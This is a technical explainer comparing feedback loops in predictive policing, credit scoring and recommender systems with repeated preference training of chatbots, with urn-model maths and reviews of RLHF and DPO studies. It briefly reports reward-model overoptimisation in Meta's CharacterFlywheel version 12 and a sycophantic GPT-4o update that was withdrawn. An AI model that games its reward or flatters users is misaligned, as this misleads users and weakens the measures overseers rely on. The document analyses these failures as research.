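# What feedback loops in predictive policing, credit scoring and recommender systems teach about repeated preference training of AI models

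## How a system's decisions become its next training data

In machine learning, a feedback loop is a cycle in which a system's decisions shape the data it learns from next. When police send patrols to places where software forecasts crime, they record more crime there, and those records feed the next forecast. Lenders find out whether someone repays only if they lend to that person. Researchers have studied loops like these for about a decade in predictive policing, credit scoring and recommender systems, the software that picks which videos, posts or products a user sees. Developers of AI chatbots now run a similar loop. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, train the model to produce more answers of the preferred kind, and then collect new preferences on the retrained model's answers.

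When a system's decisions become its next training data, an early mistake might shrink, persist or grow as data accumulate. The outcome depends on details that differ between predictive policing and the preference training of a chatbot, so any comparison of the two has to start with those details.

### Four loops side by side

| Loop | Who decides | What the system observes | What it never observes | Retrained part |
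|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol allocation | A police department, guided by a forecast for each area | Crime that patrols record, and crime that residents report | Unreported crime where no patrol went | The forecast |
| Loan approval | A lender, usually with a cut-off on a score | Repayment or default by approved borrowers | Whether rejected applicants would have repaid | The scoring model |
| Recommendation | A platform's ranking system | Clicks and viewing time on items it showed | Reactions to items it did not show | The ranking model |
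| Repeated preference training | The current model, which writes the candidate answers | Which of two answers a person or a judging model preferred | Judgements of answers the model did not write | The model itself, often by way of a second model that scores answers |

In each row, a decision determines which data the system receives. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives hiring as another example, in which an employer's software learns about the skills of only the candidates the employer hired. Outcomes that are visible only for the cases the system chose are usually called selective labels.

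A small example shows how a system's decisions can bias its next training data. Suppose two groups of loan applicants both repay 80% of the time, and a lender approves any group whose estimated repayment rate is at least 70%. The lender starts with five loans to each group. By luck, three borrowers in group A repay (60%) and all five in group B do (100%). The lender stops lending to group A and gets no more data on it, so its estimate stays at 60% indefinitely. Lending to group B continues, and its estimate drifts down to the true 80%. The loop corrects the overestimate but not the underestimate. Deliberate exploration, which here means making a few loans to group A despite its low estimate, would fix this at some cost.

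Patrols can make an existing error larger. Recorded crime raises the forecast for a district, which brings more patrols, which record more crime. Theorists model this as drawing balls from an urn and adding more of the colour drawn each time. Under some conditions the result is a runaway loop, which drives the system's estimates or choices ever further from the truth.

Preference training differs from the three older systems in what its data measure. A lender can check whether a loan was repaid, but a preference is a relative judgement. As Lambert points out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the chosen answer is often just the better of the two on offer, and both may be wrong. So even complete data on every possible answer would record what people prefer, which may differ from what is accurate or good for them.

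### Preference training, step by step

Developers start with a language model already trained on a large body of text and then, usually, on example conversations. They call the model in training the policy, because for any prompt $x$ it assigns a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y$. They sample two or more outputs for each of many prompts, and a person or a judging model picks the best one. The records of these choices are the preference data.

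Next they fit a reward model, which gives each output a score $r(x,y)$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952 and which *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) sets out in this form:

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred output and $y_l$ is the other. If their scores are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person prefers $y_w$. The chance rises to 73% if $y_w$ scores 1 point higher and 95% if it scores 3 points higher. Fitting means adjusting the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the predictions.

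The developers then train the policy to score well without straying too far from an anchor model, typically a frozen copy of the policy as it stood before this stage:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{anchor}}\big)$$

The KL term (Kullback-Leibler divergence) is zero when the two models give every output the same probability, and it grows as they part. The number $\beta$ sets the price of parting. For a given reward model this problem has an exact solution:

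$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{anchor}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

If a prompt has two possible answers, each with probability 50% under the anchor model, and their scores are 1 and 0, the trained policy gives the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time with $\beta = 1$ and 88% of the time with $\beta = 0.5$. An answer with probability zero under the anchor model stays at zero whatever its score. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, describes a similar case from practice, in which a model's search queries were all malformed. Every attempt failed the format check in the same way, and the reward stayed flat until the developers trained the model on correct examples.

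Direct preference optimisation (DPO) reaches the same target without a separate reward model. Turning the exact solution around expresses the score through the policy itself, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{anchor}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from the other. The developers can therefore train the policy directly on the comparisons, minimising

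$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{anchor}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

The process so far is a single round of training. It becomes a loop, repeated preference training, when the developers sample outputs from the new policy, collect comparisons on those outputs, and train again. The choice of anchor model then matters a good deal. If the scores in the example with $\beta = 1$ never change and the anchor model stays fixed, the better-scoring answer's share stays at 73% however many rounds follow. If each round's policy instead becomes the anchor model for the next, the share rises from 73% to 88% in the second round and 95% in the third.

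Anthropic ran an early version of the loop. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues found that their reward models became less reliable at high scores, and attributed this to a lack of data there. Roughly every week, they gave their latest policies to paid crowdworkers, mixed the new comparisons with the old, and trained new reward models and policies. Because they trained a new policy each time, errors could pass between rounds through the data but not through the policy's weights. In a test with equal amounts of data, crowdworkers preferred a policy trained on the mixture, a third of it from these updated models, to one trained only on the original comparisons. This is good evidence that fresh comparisons help over a few rounds, as judged by crowdworkers. Bai and colleagues also worried that the training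 would narrow the range of outputs and therefore of the data, so they deployed several versions of the model at once. Meta trained Llama 2 on a similar weekly schedule, according to *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), and kept 1.5 million comparisons from public datasets in the mix throughout as reference data, meaning data from outside the loop.

### How common repeated rounds are in 2026

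Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest recent account. It describes 15 versions of a model for social chat on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, built between January 2024 and April 2025. After the public launch, each cycle began with users' conversations with the deployed model. The team filtered and sampled these conversations, had annotators rank pairs of responses by how engaging they were, and fitted Bradley-Terry reward models. It then used supervised training, a short run of DPO and reinforcement learning, in that order. The anchor model was a moving average of earlier checkpoints, so it changed along with the policy, but more slowly.

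The recommendation loop and the preference loop also meet here. Part of the supervised data came from responses chosen with the help of a model that predicted whether the user would continue chatting within ten minutes, a signal much like a click. In week-long randomised tests, seven of the eight versions released after launch raised engagement. The exception was version 12, which reduced engagement depth among active users by 2.9%. The reward model scored its answers higher than its predecessor's 70.7% of the time on prompts from user traffic, well above the usual 50–65%, but only 43.7% of the time on internal prompts. Nie and colleagues diagnose overoptimisation, in which the reward model's score rises while true quality stalls or falls, although "quality" here means engagement. They have since tried to keep each new version's reward-model win rate over its predecessor below 65%. Later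 versions did better, which is consistent with the diagnosis but doesn't prove that the limit caused the improvement.

Other laboratories confirm that they use human feedback but say little about how often they repeat the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 mentions paid workers who help to improve its models through "preference selection", but its description of the training process gives no number of rounds. On its Transparency Hub, Anthropic (2026) lists user feedback among the training data for Claude Haiku 5.5. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* also lists human-preference data. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that production pipelines rarely consist of a single pass, and that developers continually revise the preference data and reward models. Lambert's account of the trade in preference data also suggests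 repeated rounds, since vendors deliver comparisons in weekly batches over contracts of, say, six weeks, and developers want comparisons of outputs from their current family of models. But he also calls this one of the most opaque parts of the pipeline, and the split between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

Preference training does not always create a feedback loop, as several open recipes from 2026 show. *Rufus-Air* (2026) trains its policy against an existing public reward model and collects no new human labels. *Limite 1B* (2026) has one short run of direct preference optimization (DPO). In *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026), an open model from NVIDIA, the DPO labels record whether an answer was correct rather than which answer someone preferred.

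Developers also combine preference training with training on tasks that a program can check, such as code that must pass tests. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) trains on 21 task environments at once, throughout which it uses a reward model fitted to human preferences, and ends with a stage on preferences alone. Its successor, described in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), runs both kinds of training together and sends each sample to either a checking program or a reward model. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) uses checkable rewards where possible and a learned reward model where no clear right answer exists. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) uses no reward model, on the grounds that its noise could dominate the training signal. Developers often skip preference tuning for reasoning and agent work, according to *What Broke & Why*.

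Developers still commonly use preference data to train general-purpose chatbots, but less than before on tasks that programs can grade. Public documents don't show how many developers train a model on preference data shaped by its earlier outputs, or how often they do it. The practice is most likely in open-ended conversation, where no program can check the answer.

### Loops that distort the sample and loops that change people

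Pagan and colleagues reviewed 27 papers on automated decisions and classified feedback loops by the part of the pipeline that a decision affects. Sampling loops change who uses the system. For example, when a voice assistant handles some accents badly, those speakers stop using it, and later training data come from everyone else. In an ML model loop, people still use the system, but its decisions determine whose outcomes enter the training data. Selective labels are an example. Individual loops change the people themselves, as when a news feed shifts its readers' opinions.

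Two more types of loop affect what is measured. When a repaid loan raises the borrower's credit score, that is a feature loop. An outcome loop arises when a lender predicts a high risk of default and charges a higher interest rate, which itself makes default more likely. This is a clear example of performative prediction, in which a prediction changes the distribution of the outcomes it predicts, though Pagan and colleagues note that any of their five types can produce this effect.

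The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A lender can repair a distorted sample by approving a few applicants it would normally reject, but once a feed has changed readers' opinions, extra sampling can't recover the ones they held before.

Pagan and colleagues also simulated each type of loop on an invented platform with 1,000 users in two groups, one more interested than the other in a particular item. When users who received no recommendation left, and newcomers resembled those who stayed, the less interested group shrank from 504 users to 89. When the platform learned only from users to whom it had recommended the item, its predictions soon became accurate for the more interested group. Predictions for the other group took far longer to improve, and did so only because noise occasionally pushed someone over the threshold for a recommendation. The individual loop polarised the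 users, but the simulation assumed that every recommendation strengthens an interest, which made polarisation nearly inevitable. The feature loop removed an error that the researchers had planted at the start, which shows that feedback is not always harmful.

Repeated preference training can contain several of these loops at once. It always has an ML model loop, because the comparisons cover only outputs that the model wrote. It also has a sampling loop if dissatisfied users leave and developers train on feedback from those who stay. Studies would have to establish whether people also come to like the style of the chatbot they use every day, which would be an individual loop. Users of a public app are probably more exposed to this effect than annotators on a short contract.

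### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can show what must follow from stated assumptions, for instance that an estimate never improves without new data, but not that the assumptions hold in Chicago or in a chatbot. Simulations quantify the same reasoning, and some start from real arrest or loan records. But simulating policing requires assuming a true crime rate that nobody has measured, and Pagan and colleagues complain that much of this work uses ad hoc models that are hard to compare.

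Randomised experiments can establish that a change caused an effect in the place and period tested. Meta's tests ran for seven days each, too short to detect a slow shift in what users want, and the company concedes that model updates do not explain all of the growth in engagement over the project. Audits of deployed systems can cover years of real decisions, but the system being audited has often filtered the records that the auditor reads.

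Researchers can study the loop in preference training directly by retraining a language model for several rounds and varying one thing at a time. These experiments come closest to actual preference training, but their realism is limited because a judging model often stands in for people and the rounds may be few. Case reports are more realistic but offer little control. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after the model had become sycophantic (pleasing users at the expense of accuracy or their interests). This shows that such a failure can reach a widely used product, but one case is not enough to estimate how often a loop would produce it.

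## Theory: what a system learns when it sees only where it looks

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) reduces the patrol loop to an urn of coloured balls. A police department has one officer and two districts, A and B, and each ball stands for a crime recorded in one of them. Every morning the department draws a ball at random, puts it back, and sends the officer to the matching district. If the officer discovers a crime there, the department adds a ball for that district. A district's chance of a patrol therefore equals its share of all recorded crime.

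The model's assumptions favor the software. An officer who visits district A discovers a crime with probability $\lambda_A$, A's true crime rate, and an officer who visits B discovers one with probability $\lambda_B$. Nobody records crimes selectively, and the rates never change. The only flaw is that a district without a patrol adds nothing to the records that day. Ensign and colleagues ask whether patrols end up in proportion to crime, so that a district with 30% of the crime gets 30% of the patrols.

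### Equal crime rates

Suppose first that both districts have the same crime rate. The urn stays the same on days when the officer finds nothing, so the crime rate affects only how quickly the urn changes. Ignoring those days, the process is the standard Pólya urn, which dates from 1923. Renlund (2010) recounts in *Generalized Pólya urns via stochastic approximation* that it began as a model of contagion in which each new case makes the next one more likely.

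If the urn starts with one ball for each district, the first discovery is in A half the time, and A then has two of the three balls. So the chance that the first two discoveries are both in A is 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3. The chance that both are in B is also 1/3, which leaves 1/3 for one in each. However long the process runs, every possible split of the discoveries between A and B is equally likely. A's share eventually settles, but it can settle anywhere between 0 and 100%.

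With $n_A$ and $n_B$ starting balls, A's final share $x$ is a random draw from a Beta distribution, whose density is

$$f(x) \propto x^{\,n_A-1}(1-x)^{\,n_B-1}$$

The right answer is 50%. With ten starting balls each, about two-thirds of urns finish with A between 39% and 61%. With 100 each, about two-thirds finish within 3.5 points of 50%. But a longer history helps only if it was accurate. An urn that starts with 60 balls for A and 40 for B finishes at 60% on average, and later records don't move that average towards 50%. The weight of new records also matters. *Almost sure and moment convergence for triangular Pólya urns* (Janson, 2024) gives the limit when each draw adds $b$ balls as a Beta distribution with parameters $n_A/b$ and $n_B/b$ instead of $n_A$ and $n_B$. So starting with ten balls each and adding ten per discovery leads to the same spread of outcomes as starting with one each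 and adding one.

This loop preserves early errors but doesn't enlarge them on average, so it isn't a runaway loop. If the department instead chose a district each morning by tossing a fair coin, it would find as much crime in one district as in the other, and the records would approach an even split.

### Rates of 10% and 11%

Now let B have slightly more crime, 11% against 10%. B should get 11/21 of the patrols, or 52.4%. If $x$ is B's share of the balls, the probability that the next new ball belongs to B is

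$$\frac{\lambda_B\,x}{\lambda_B\,x+\lambda_A\,(1-x)}$$

At $x$ = 50% this is 52.4%, which is correct. But once B's share reaches 52.4%, the next new ball belongs to B with probability 54.8%, and this probability keeps rising as B's share grows. B's higher crime rate counts twice in the urn, because officers find more crime per visit there and because the department then sends more visits. The drift stops only at $x=0$ or $x=1$, and only $x=1$ is stable. Ensign and colleagues use a theorem from Renlund's paper to show that the patrols end up wholly in B with probability 1.

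Whether that is a failure depends on the aim. A department that wants its one officer to catch as many criminals as possible should patrol only B, which yields 11 discoveries per 100 days against about 10.5 with proportional patrols. But the estimate is wrong. The records show almost no crime in A, which actually has ten-elevenths as much as B.

### How fast the urn drifts

The proof concerns only the limit, and "runaway" suggests speed. A short calculation, which Ensign and colleagues do not make, gives the speed. Each district's balls grow in proportion to their own number, like savings at compound interest, and B's rate of growth is 1.1 times A's. It follows that, in the long run,

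$$n_B = C\, n_A^{1.1}$$

where $C$ depends on the starting balls and on early luck. Janson proves a rigorous version, in which the slower colour keeps growing as a power of the number of draws (here about 0.91). So patrols to A never stop altogether, though they become ever rarer.

The odds on B are $n_B/n_A = C\,n_A^{0.1}$, so for them to rise tenfold, the number of A's balls must grow by a factor of $10^{10}$. If an urn starts with ten balls for each district and there is one patrol a day, then, leaving chance aside, B's share rises from 50% to about 60% in thirty years. That rise is roughly as large as the scatter from early luck. B's share takes some 28 billion years to reach 91%, or odds of ten to one.

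The odds rise sooner when the gap in crime rates is wider. Ensign and colleagues use rates of 3.69 and 2.82 incidents a day for two districts of Oakland, which gives an exponent of 1.31. The number of balls for the quieter district then needs to grow only about 1,700-fold for the odds to rise tenfold.

Discarding old records has a much larger effect. PredPol, the commercial forecasting system that Ensign and colleagues set out to model, learns from a limited window of past records and gives recent ones more weight. They imitate this by letting each ball vanish with a probability of 1% a day. To see why it matters, take the logarithm of the odds on B. With one patrol a day it rises daily by about

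$$\frac{\lambda_B-\lambda_A}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of balls in the urn. If the department keeps every record, $N$ grows without limit and each day's discovery moves the share less than the last one did. If records expire, $N$ levels off where new balls replace lost ones, and the drift keeps its speed. At rates of 10% and 11%, $N$ levels off near 11, and the tenfold rise takes a little under seven years.

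With so few balls, chance can outweigh this drift, and A can end up with all the patrols. Once a district has no balls left, the department never goes there again. A force with 100 patrols a day would have 100 times as many balls, the same average drift and much less noise.

### The Oakland runs

Ensign and colleagues simulated their urn with data from an earlier study of Oakland by Lum and Isaac. They took the starting number of balls for each district from past incident records: 609 for the busiest district, 379 for the runner-up and 7 for a district picked at random. They based the true crime rates on estimates of daily drug use, which were 3.69, 2.82 and 2.36 in the same order. If patrols were in proportion to these rates, the busiest district would get 56.7% of them when paired with the runner-up and 61.0% when paired with the random district. But in 1,000 runs of 1,000 days each, with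 1% of the balls removed each day, both pairings converged to sending every patrol to the busiest district.

The pairing with the random district is weaker evidence of a runaway loop than it looks, because the urn began with 609 balls for the busiest district and 7 for the random one. The busiest district therefore already had 98.9% of the patrols on the first day.

Ensign and colleagues add that they found similar results without decay, but for the two busiest districts that is hard to reconcile with the urn model's arithmetic. Leaving chance aside, the busiest district's share should rise from 62% to about 94% in 1,000 days if old records expire, but only to about 70% if they don't. "Runaway" therefore fairly describes a system that discards old records. If a department keeps all its records and the districts' crime rates are similar, the records it started with matter far more than the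 drift over any period it is likely to plan for.

### Patrol rules that favour the leader

All of this assumes that patrols are assigned in exact proportion to the records. *The Urn of Hill, Lane and Sudderth* (Franchini, 2025) reviews urns in which the chance of drawing a color next can be any function of that color's current share. The share tends to grow when this chance is higher than the share and to shrink when it is lower. In one example, each new customer looks at three earlier purchases and follows the majority with probability $p$. The market tends to an even split if $p$ is at most 5/6. Above that, an even split is unstable and one product pulls ahead.

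A police department could assign patrols by the same rule. If it looked at three random records each morning and followed the majority 90% of the time, two districts with identical crime rates would settle at about 85% and 15% of the patrols. Early luck would decide which district got the 85%. A department that always patrols the district at the top of its list follows an even steeper rule, and equal crime rates don't prevent an uneven split there either.

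Some methods of training language models also reinforce an early lead more strongly than a standard Pólya urn does. In a toy experiment with three correct answers, *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) found that the answer with the highest initial probability came up more often, received larger updates and eventually displaced the other two. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, without a penalty for moving away from an anchor model, such training converges to a single answer with probability 1.

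### Crimes that residents report

Residents can report a crime whether or not an officer is nearby, so their reports supply data from outside the loop. Ensign and colleagues give discovered crimes a weight $w_d$ and reported crimes a weight $w_r$, which add up to 1, and assume that residents report at the true rate everywhere. Let B be the busier district, and let $s$ be A's true share of crime. A's long-run share of the patrols is then

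$$x^* = \frac{1+\kappa}{2}-\sqrt{\left(\frac{1+\kappa}{2}\right)^2-\kappa s}\,,\qquad \kappa=\frac{w_r(\lambda_A+\lambda_B)}{w_d(\lambda_B-\lambda_A)}$$

For the two busiest Oakland districts, $s$ = 2.82/6.51 = 43.3%. With equal weights, $\kappa$ = 6.51/0.87 = 7.48, which gives $x^*$ = 40.1%, so the busier district gets 59.9% of patrols instead of 56.7%. Putting other weights into the formula gives the rest of this table, which is not in the paper.

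| Weight on residents' reports | Long-run share of patrols for the busier district |
|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 10% | 77.6% |
| 50% | 59.9% |
| 90% | 57.0% |
| 100% | 56.7% (the true share) |

Even a small weight on reports prevents the complete takeover, but a fixed exaggeration remains, which is modest at equal weights. Ensign and colleagues observe that the urn also comes close to the right split when one district has nearly all the crime. That is true in percentage points, but with equal weights a very quiet district still gets only about half the patrols its crime warrants.

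*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) proves a similar but more general result. Even a weak signal that the model does not influence can steer repeated retraining if the training is suitably regularised, for instance by penalising large predictions.

That reassurance depends on accurate reports, and residents of some districts report crime much less than others. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Bogotá in which software trained on victims' reports predicted fewer hotspots in districts with low reporting, whatever their actual crime rate.

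### Filtering the records

The department can correct for the double counting by keeping each record with a probability equal to the other district's share of the patrols. Suppose that 90% of patrols go to A and 10% to B, and that the true rates are again 10% and 11%. Out of 1,000 patrols, the 900 in A discover 90 crimes and the 100 in B discover 11. On average, the department keeps 10% of the records from A, which leaves 9, and 90% of those from B, which leaves 9.9. The ratio of 9 to 9.9 equals the true ratio of 10 to 11.

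This works for any split. If a share $p$ of patrols goes to A, the department can expect to keep records in the ratio

$$p\,\lambda_A\,(1-p)\;:\;(1-p)\,\lambda_B\,p \;=\; \lambda_A:\lambda_B$$

In the urn model, the department draws a second ball after each discovery and adds the new ball only if the two draws differ in colour. The urn's composition then converges to the true ratio of crime rates, whatever its starting mix.

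The filter discards about 81% of the department's records at a 90/10 patrol split, and about 98% at 99/1. Ensign and colleagues point out that it is a variant of Horvitz-Thompson estimation, a 1952 method for surveys in which some people are more likely than others to be sampled. The 1952 method keeps every record and divides each count by the probability of collecting it, which is called propensity weighting. At a 90/10 split, A's 90 crimes become 90/0.9 = 100, and B's 11 become 11/0.1 = 110. But each recorded crime in B now counts ten times, so a chance rise or fall there moves the estimate a good deal, and the smaller a district's chance of a patrol, the noisier its estimate.

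A department could also count its visits and divide discoveries by visits, which gives 90/900 and 11/100. This avoids the urn's mistake but introduces a smaller one. Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017), in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias*, prove that when a procedure gathers more data on whatever has looked good so far, simple averages tend to be too low. The lender who gave up on a group after an unlucky first five loans is an extreme case.

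With filtering, both pairings in the Oakland urns appeared to converge to the true split. The pairing that started at 98.9% was the more demanding test.

Ensign and colleagues then tried the filter on PredPol itself, using the implementation from Lum and Isaac's study. PredPol treats crimes like earthquakes with aftershocks. Its forecast for district $r$ at time $t$ is

$$\lambda_r(t)=\mu_r+\sum_{t_i<t}\theta\,\omega\,e^{-\omega(t-t_i)}$$

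This is a background rate $\mu_r$ plus a bump for each earlier recorded crime, at time $t_i$, where $\theta$ sets the size of the bumps and $\omega$ sets how fast they fade. Each simulated day, the program trained on the previous 180 days of records and produced a forecast for each of two districts. The researchers then randomly chose one district to patrol, with probability proportional to its forecast. They repeated each one-year simulation 300 times.

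Without the filter, the forecasts varied widely between runs and did not settle on the true ratio, whereas the urn moved steadily towards the busier district. A system with a short memory amplifies chance as well as real differences, so chance could plausibly explain some of the variation. With the filter, the forecasts hovered around the true ratio but remained noisy.

Adding residents' reports did not by itself remove the problem. When the records include both reported and discovered crimes, Ensign and colleagues filter only the discovered ones and give full weight to reports from the district without a patrol. They want each district to add records at its own crime rate, wherever the officer goes. With this filter, the forecasts again appeared to converge correctly. The filter changes only the program's inputs, so a police department could use it without access to the vendor's code.

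### Learning without a filter

A learner can also escape the loop by modelling what it fails to observe. *Fair Algorithms for Learning in Allocation Problems* (Elzayn, Jabbari and colleagues, 2018) assumes that $v$ officers in a district with $c$ crimes catch $\min(v, c)$ of them. If there are more officers than crimes, the department learns the exact number of crimes; otherwise it learns only that there were at least $v$.

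Their algorithm assumes that daily crime counts in each district follow a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts of independent events. It estimates each district's average, treating the capped counts as lower bounds, and deploys officers each day as if its latest estimates were correct. Elzayn and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to the best deployment that meets their fairness condition, without a separate phase of exploration. They also found that the Poisson assumption was a good fit for crimes reported in Philadelphia between 2006 and 2016.

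The assumption lets the algorithm use the days when it observed every crime to infer how many it missed on other days. Elzayn and colleagues prove that, without any assumption about the shape of the distribution, an algorithm guaranteed to reach a fair deployment must at some point send vast numbers of officers to each district in turn.

They also dispute the goal of proportional patrols. They define a deployment as fair if people who commit a crime face about the same chance of arrest in every district. If officers stopped people at random, fairness would require patrols in proportion to population, whatever the crime rates.

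*Decision making with limited feedback* (2018), from the group that built the urn model, aims to minimise the number of uncaught crimes. The department can't observe that number, but it can observe how many officers found nothing to do. Suppose three districts have 2, 1 and 4 crimes, and the department sends them 1, 3 and 0 of its four officers. Five crimes go uncaught and two officers are idle. The difference of three is the total number of crimes minus the number of officers. No deployment can change that difference, so minimising idle officers also minimises uncaught crimes.

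This means a known learning algorithm applies. Over $T$ days, the number of extra crimes it leaves uncaught, compared with the best fixed deployment, grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$, so the average daily excess shrinks towards zero. If residents reported every crime, this bound would still grow as $\sqrt{T}$, but would depend less strongly on the number of officers. In this model, seeing only some crimes slows a well-designed algorithm's learning but doesn't prevent it.

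### What the correction takes for granted

The filter works only if officers record crime at its true rate wherever they go. Suppose districts A and B have equal crime, but officers in A record 12 incidents for every 10 that officers in B would record. The filtered urn settles at 12/22, or 54.5%, for A, because the filter corrects for where officers are sent but not for how they record crime there. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that crime data are skewed by area and type of crime, and that their solutions might fail if officers don't record crime at its true rate.

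Every district must also have some chance of a visit, and the department must know that chance. In the simulations it does, because it chooses districts by lottery. If a department always patrols the top-ranked district, every other district has a probability of zero, and no filter or weight can recover records that don't exist. The department would have to explore by sending some patrols where the forecast is low. With hundreds of districts instead of two, most probabilities are small even under a lottery, and Ensign and colleagues expect technical difficulties in that case. The developers of a language model have one advantage, since the policy assigns a known probability to each answer it samples, but they face the same difficulty with answers the policy almost never produces.

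Finally, the urn leaves out deterrence by assuming that patrols don't change a district's crime rate. Elzayn and colleagues leave it out too, counting only arrests. Suppose instead that a full-time patrol cuts a district's crime by 20%, and a part-time one by proportionally less. With starting rates of 10% in A and 11% in B, the unfiltered urn settles with about 71% of patrols in B instead of all of them. At that point, both districts have the same crime rate, 9.4%. If a full-time patrol cuts crime by less than about 9%, all patrols still end up in B. These figures are calculated from the urn's rules and depend on a deterrent effect that can't be estimated from patrol records alone, because fewer discoveries could mean less crime or fewer visits.

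## Theory: what happens when the system changes the people it predicts

The urn model holds crime rates fixed, so recorded rates can always be compared with true ones. A recommender system can change the preferences it estimates, so there may be no fixed answer for it to learn. For example, watching the football clips it recommends may make someone like football more.

### Interests that feed on themselves

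Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, a paper from DeepMind, describe a user's interest in item $a$ at step $t$ by a number $\mu_t(a)$, positive for liking and negative for disliking. In their simulation, the user clicks on an item with probability $\sigma(\mu)$, the same curve as in the Bradley-Terry formula, so an interest of 1 gives a 73% chance of a click. The interest then moves by a small step:

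$$\mu_{t+1}(a)=\begin{cases}\mu_t(a)+\delta(a) & \text{if the user clicks}\\ \mu_t(a)-\delta(a) & \text{if the user does not}\end{cases}$$

With $\delta$ = 0.01, an interest of 1 rises by 0.0046 per showing on average, because clicks outnumber misses by 73 to 27. An interest of −1 falls by the same amount. Interest in items that the system doesn't show doesn't change.

Jiang and colleagues call the user's interests weakly degenerate if, with probability 1, their distance from the starting point eventually exceeds any limit one cares to name, even if they come back in between. Strong degeneracy means that they go and don't come back:

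$$\text{weak: }\limsup_{t\to\infty}\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert=\infty \qquad\qquad \text{strong: }\lim_{t\to\infty}\lVert\mu_t-\mu_0\rVert=\infty$$

A degenerate loop is a feedback loop that pushes users' interests, or the range of outputs, to an extreme in this way.

Two theorems give sufficient conditions for degeneracy when the system shows a single item repeatedly. Weak degeneracy follows if there is some level $\mu_\circ$ such that each showing has a chance of raising any interest at or above it and a chance of lowering any interest at or below it, and if these chances vary continuously with the interest. From anywhere in a bounded range, the interest then has at least some fixed chance of leaving that range in the next $n$ steps, so with unlimited showings it will eventually leave. The condition is mild enough that even a walk directed by fair coin tosses meets it.

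Strong degeneracy needs real self-reinforcement. The steps must be bounded, and there must be an $\epsilon>0$ such that

$$\mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t]>\epsilon \text{ for all high enough } \mu_t,\qquad \mathbb{E}[\mu_{t+1}-\mu_t]<-\epsilon \text{ for all low enough } \mu_t$$

This second theorem covers only about half the items in Jiang and colleagues' simulation, although they state that, by this theorem, the interest in every item goes to plus or minus infinity. They draw each $\delta(a)$ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, and where $\delta$ is negative, a click lowers the interest, so the average step is back towards zero. The first theorem still applies to those items, but it has no practical effect, because under the simulation's rules an interest with $\delta$ = −0.01 mostly stays within 0.2 of zero and would need more than $10^{20}$ showings to get from there to 1.

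### Why accuracy and exploration can speed it up

Jiang and colleagues simulated a system that showed five of its 100 items at each step for 5,000 steps. They compared five ways of choosing the items, averaging the results over 30 runs.

| Rule, fastest degeneration first | Items it shows |
|---|---|
| Optimal oracle | The five with the largest $\delta$ |
| Oracle | The five with the highest current interest, which it knows exactly |
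| Thompson sampling | The five highest after a random draw from the plausible click rates of each item |
| Upper confidence bound | Untried items first, then those with the highest click rate plus a bonus for being little tried |
| Random | Any five |

Every rule except random choice soon narrowed to five items. The long-run formulas in the paper's appendix imply that the optimal oracle moves interests at least seven times as fast as random choice. Random choice also degenerates, but slowly.

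The oracle has a perfectly accurate model of the user, yet it degenerates faster than the two rules that have to learn from clicks. It always shows the items the user already likes best, which the user is most likely to click on and so to like even more. A system with an uncertain estimate of the user's tastes shows a wider range of items.

A lot of exploration slows degeneration, but a little can speed it up. Suppose the system shows one item per step, and the user's interest in item A starts at 1 with $\delta$ = 0.002, while interest in B starts at 0.5 with $\delta$ = 0.01. The oracle shows A every time, and after 5,000 steps interest in A has risen by about 9. If it had shown B every time, interest in B would have risen by about 48. An oracle with some noise in its scores occasionally shows B, whose score climbs until it overtakes A's. When Jiang and colleagues added noise to the oracle's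 scores, degeneration sped up at first, then slowed steadily as the noise grew.

In the patrol model, exploration corrected an estimate of something fixed, but when the system can change people's interests, exploration also reveals which interests are easiest to inflate.

### A pool that has to keep growing

If interest in an item degenerates when the system keeps showing it indefinitely, one remedy is to cap the number of times each item is shown, which requires adding new items. The simulation makes 50,000 showings over 10,000 steps. With a fixed pool of 100 items, each item is shown 500 times on average. If the pool grows with the square root of time, it reaches 600 items and the average falls to 83. If it grows by five items per step, it reaches 50,100 items and the average is about one. When the pool grows more slowly than linearly, the average rises without limit, so any cap will eventually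 be exceeded.

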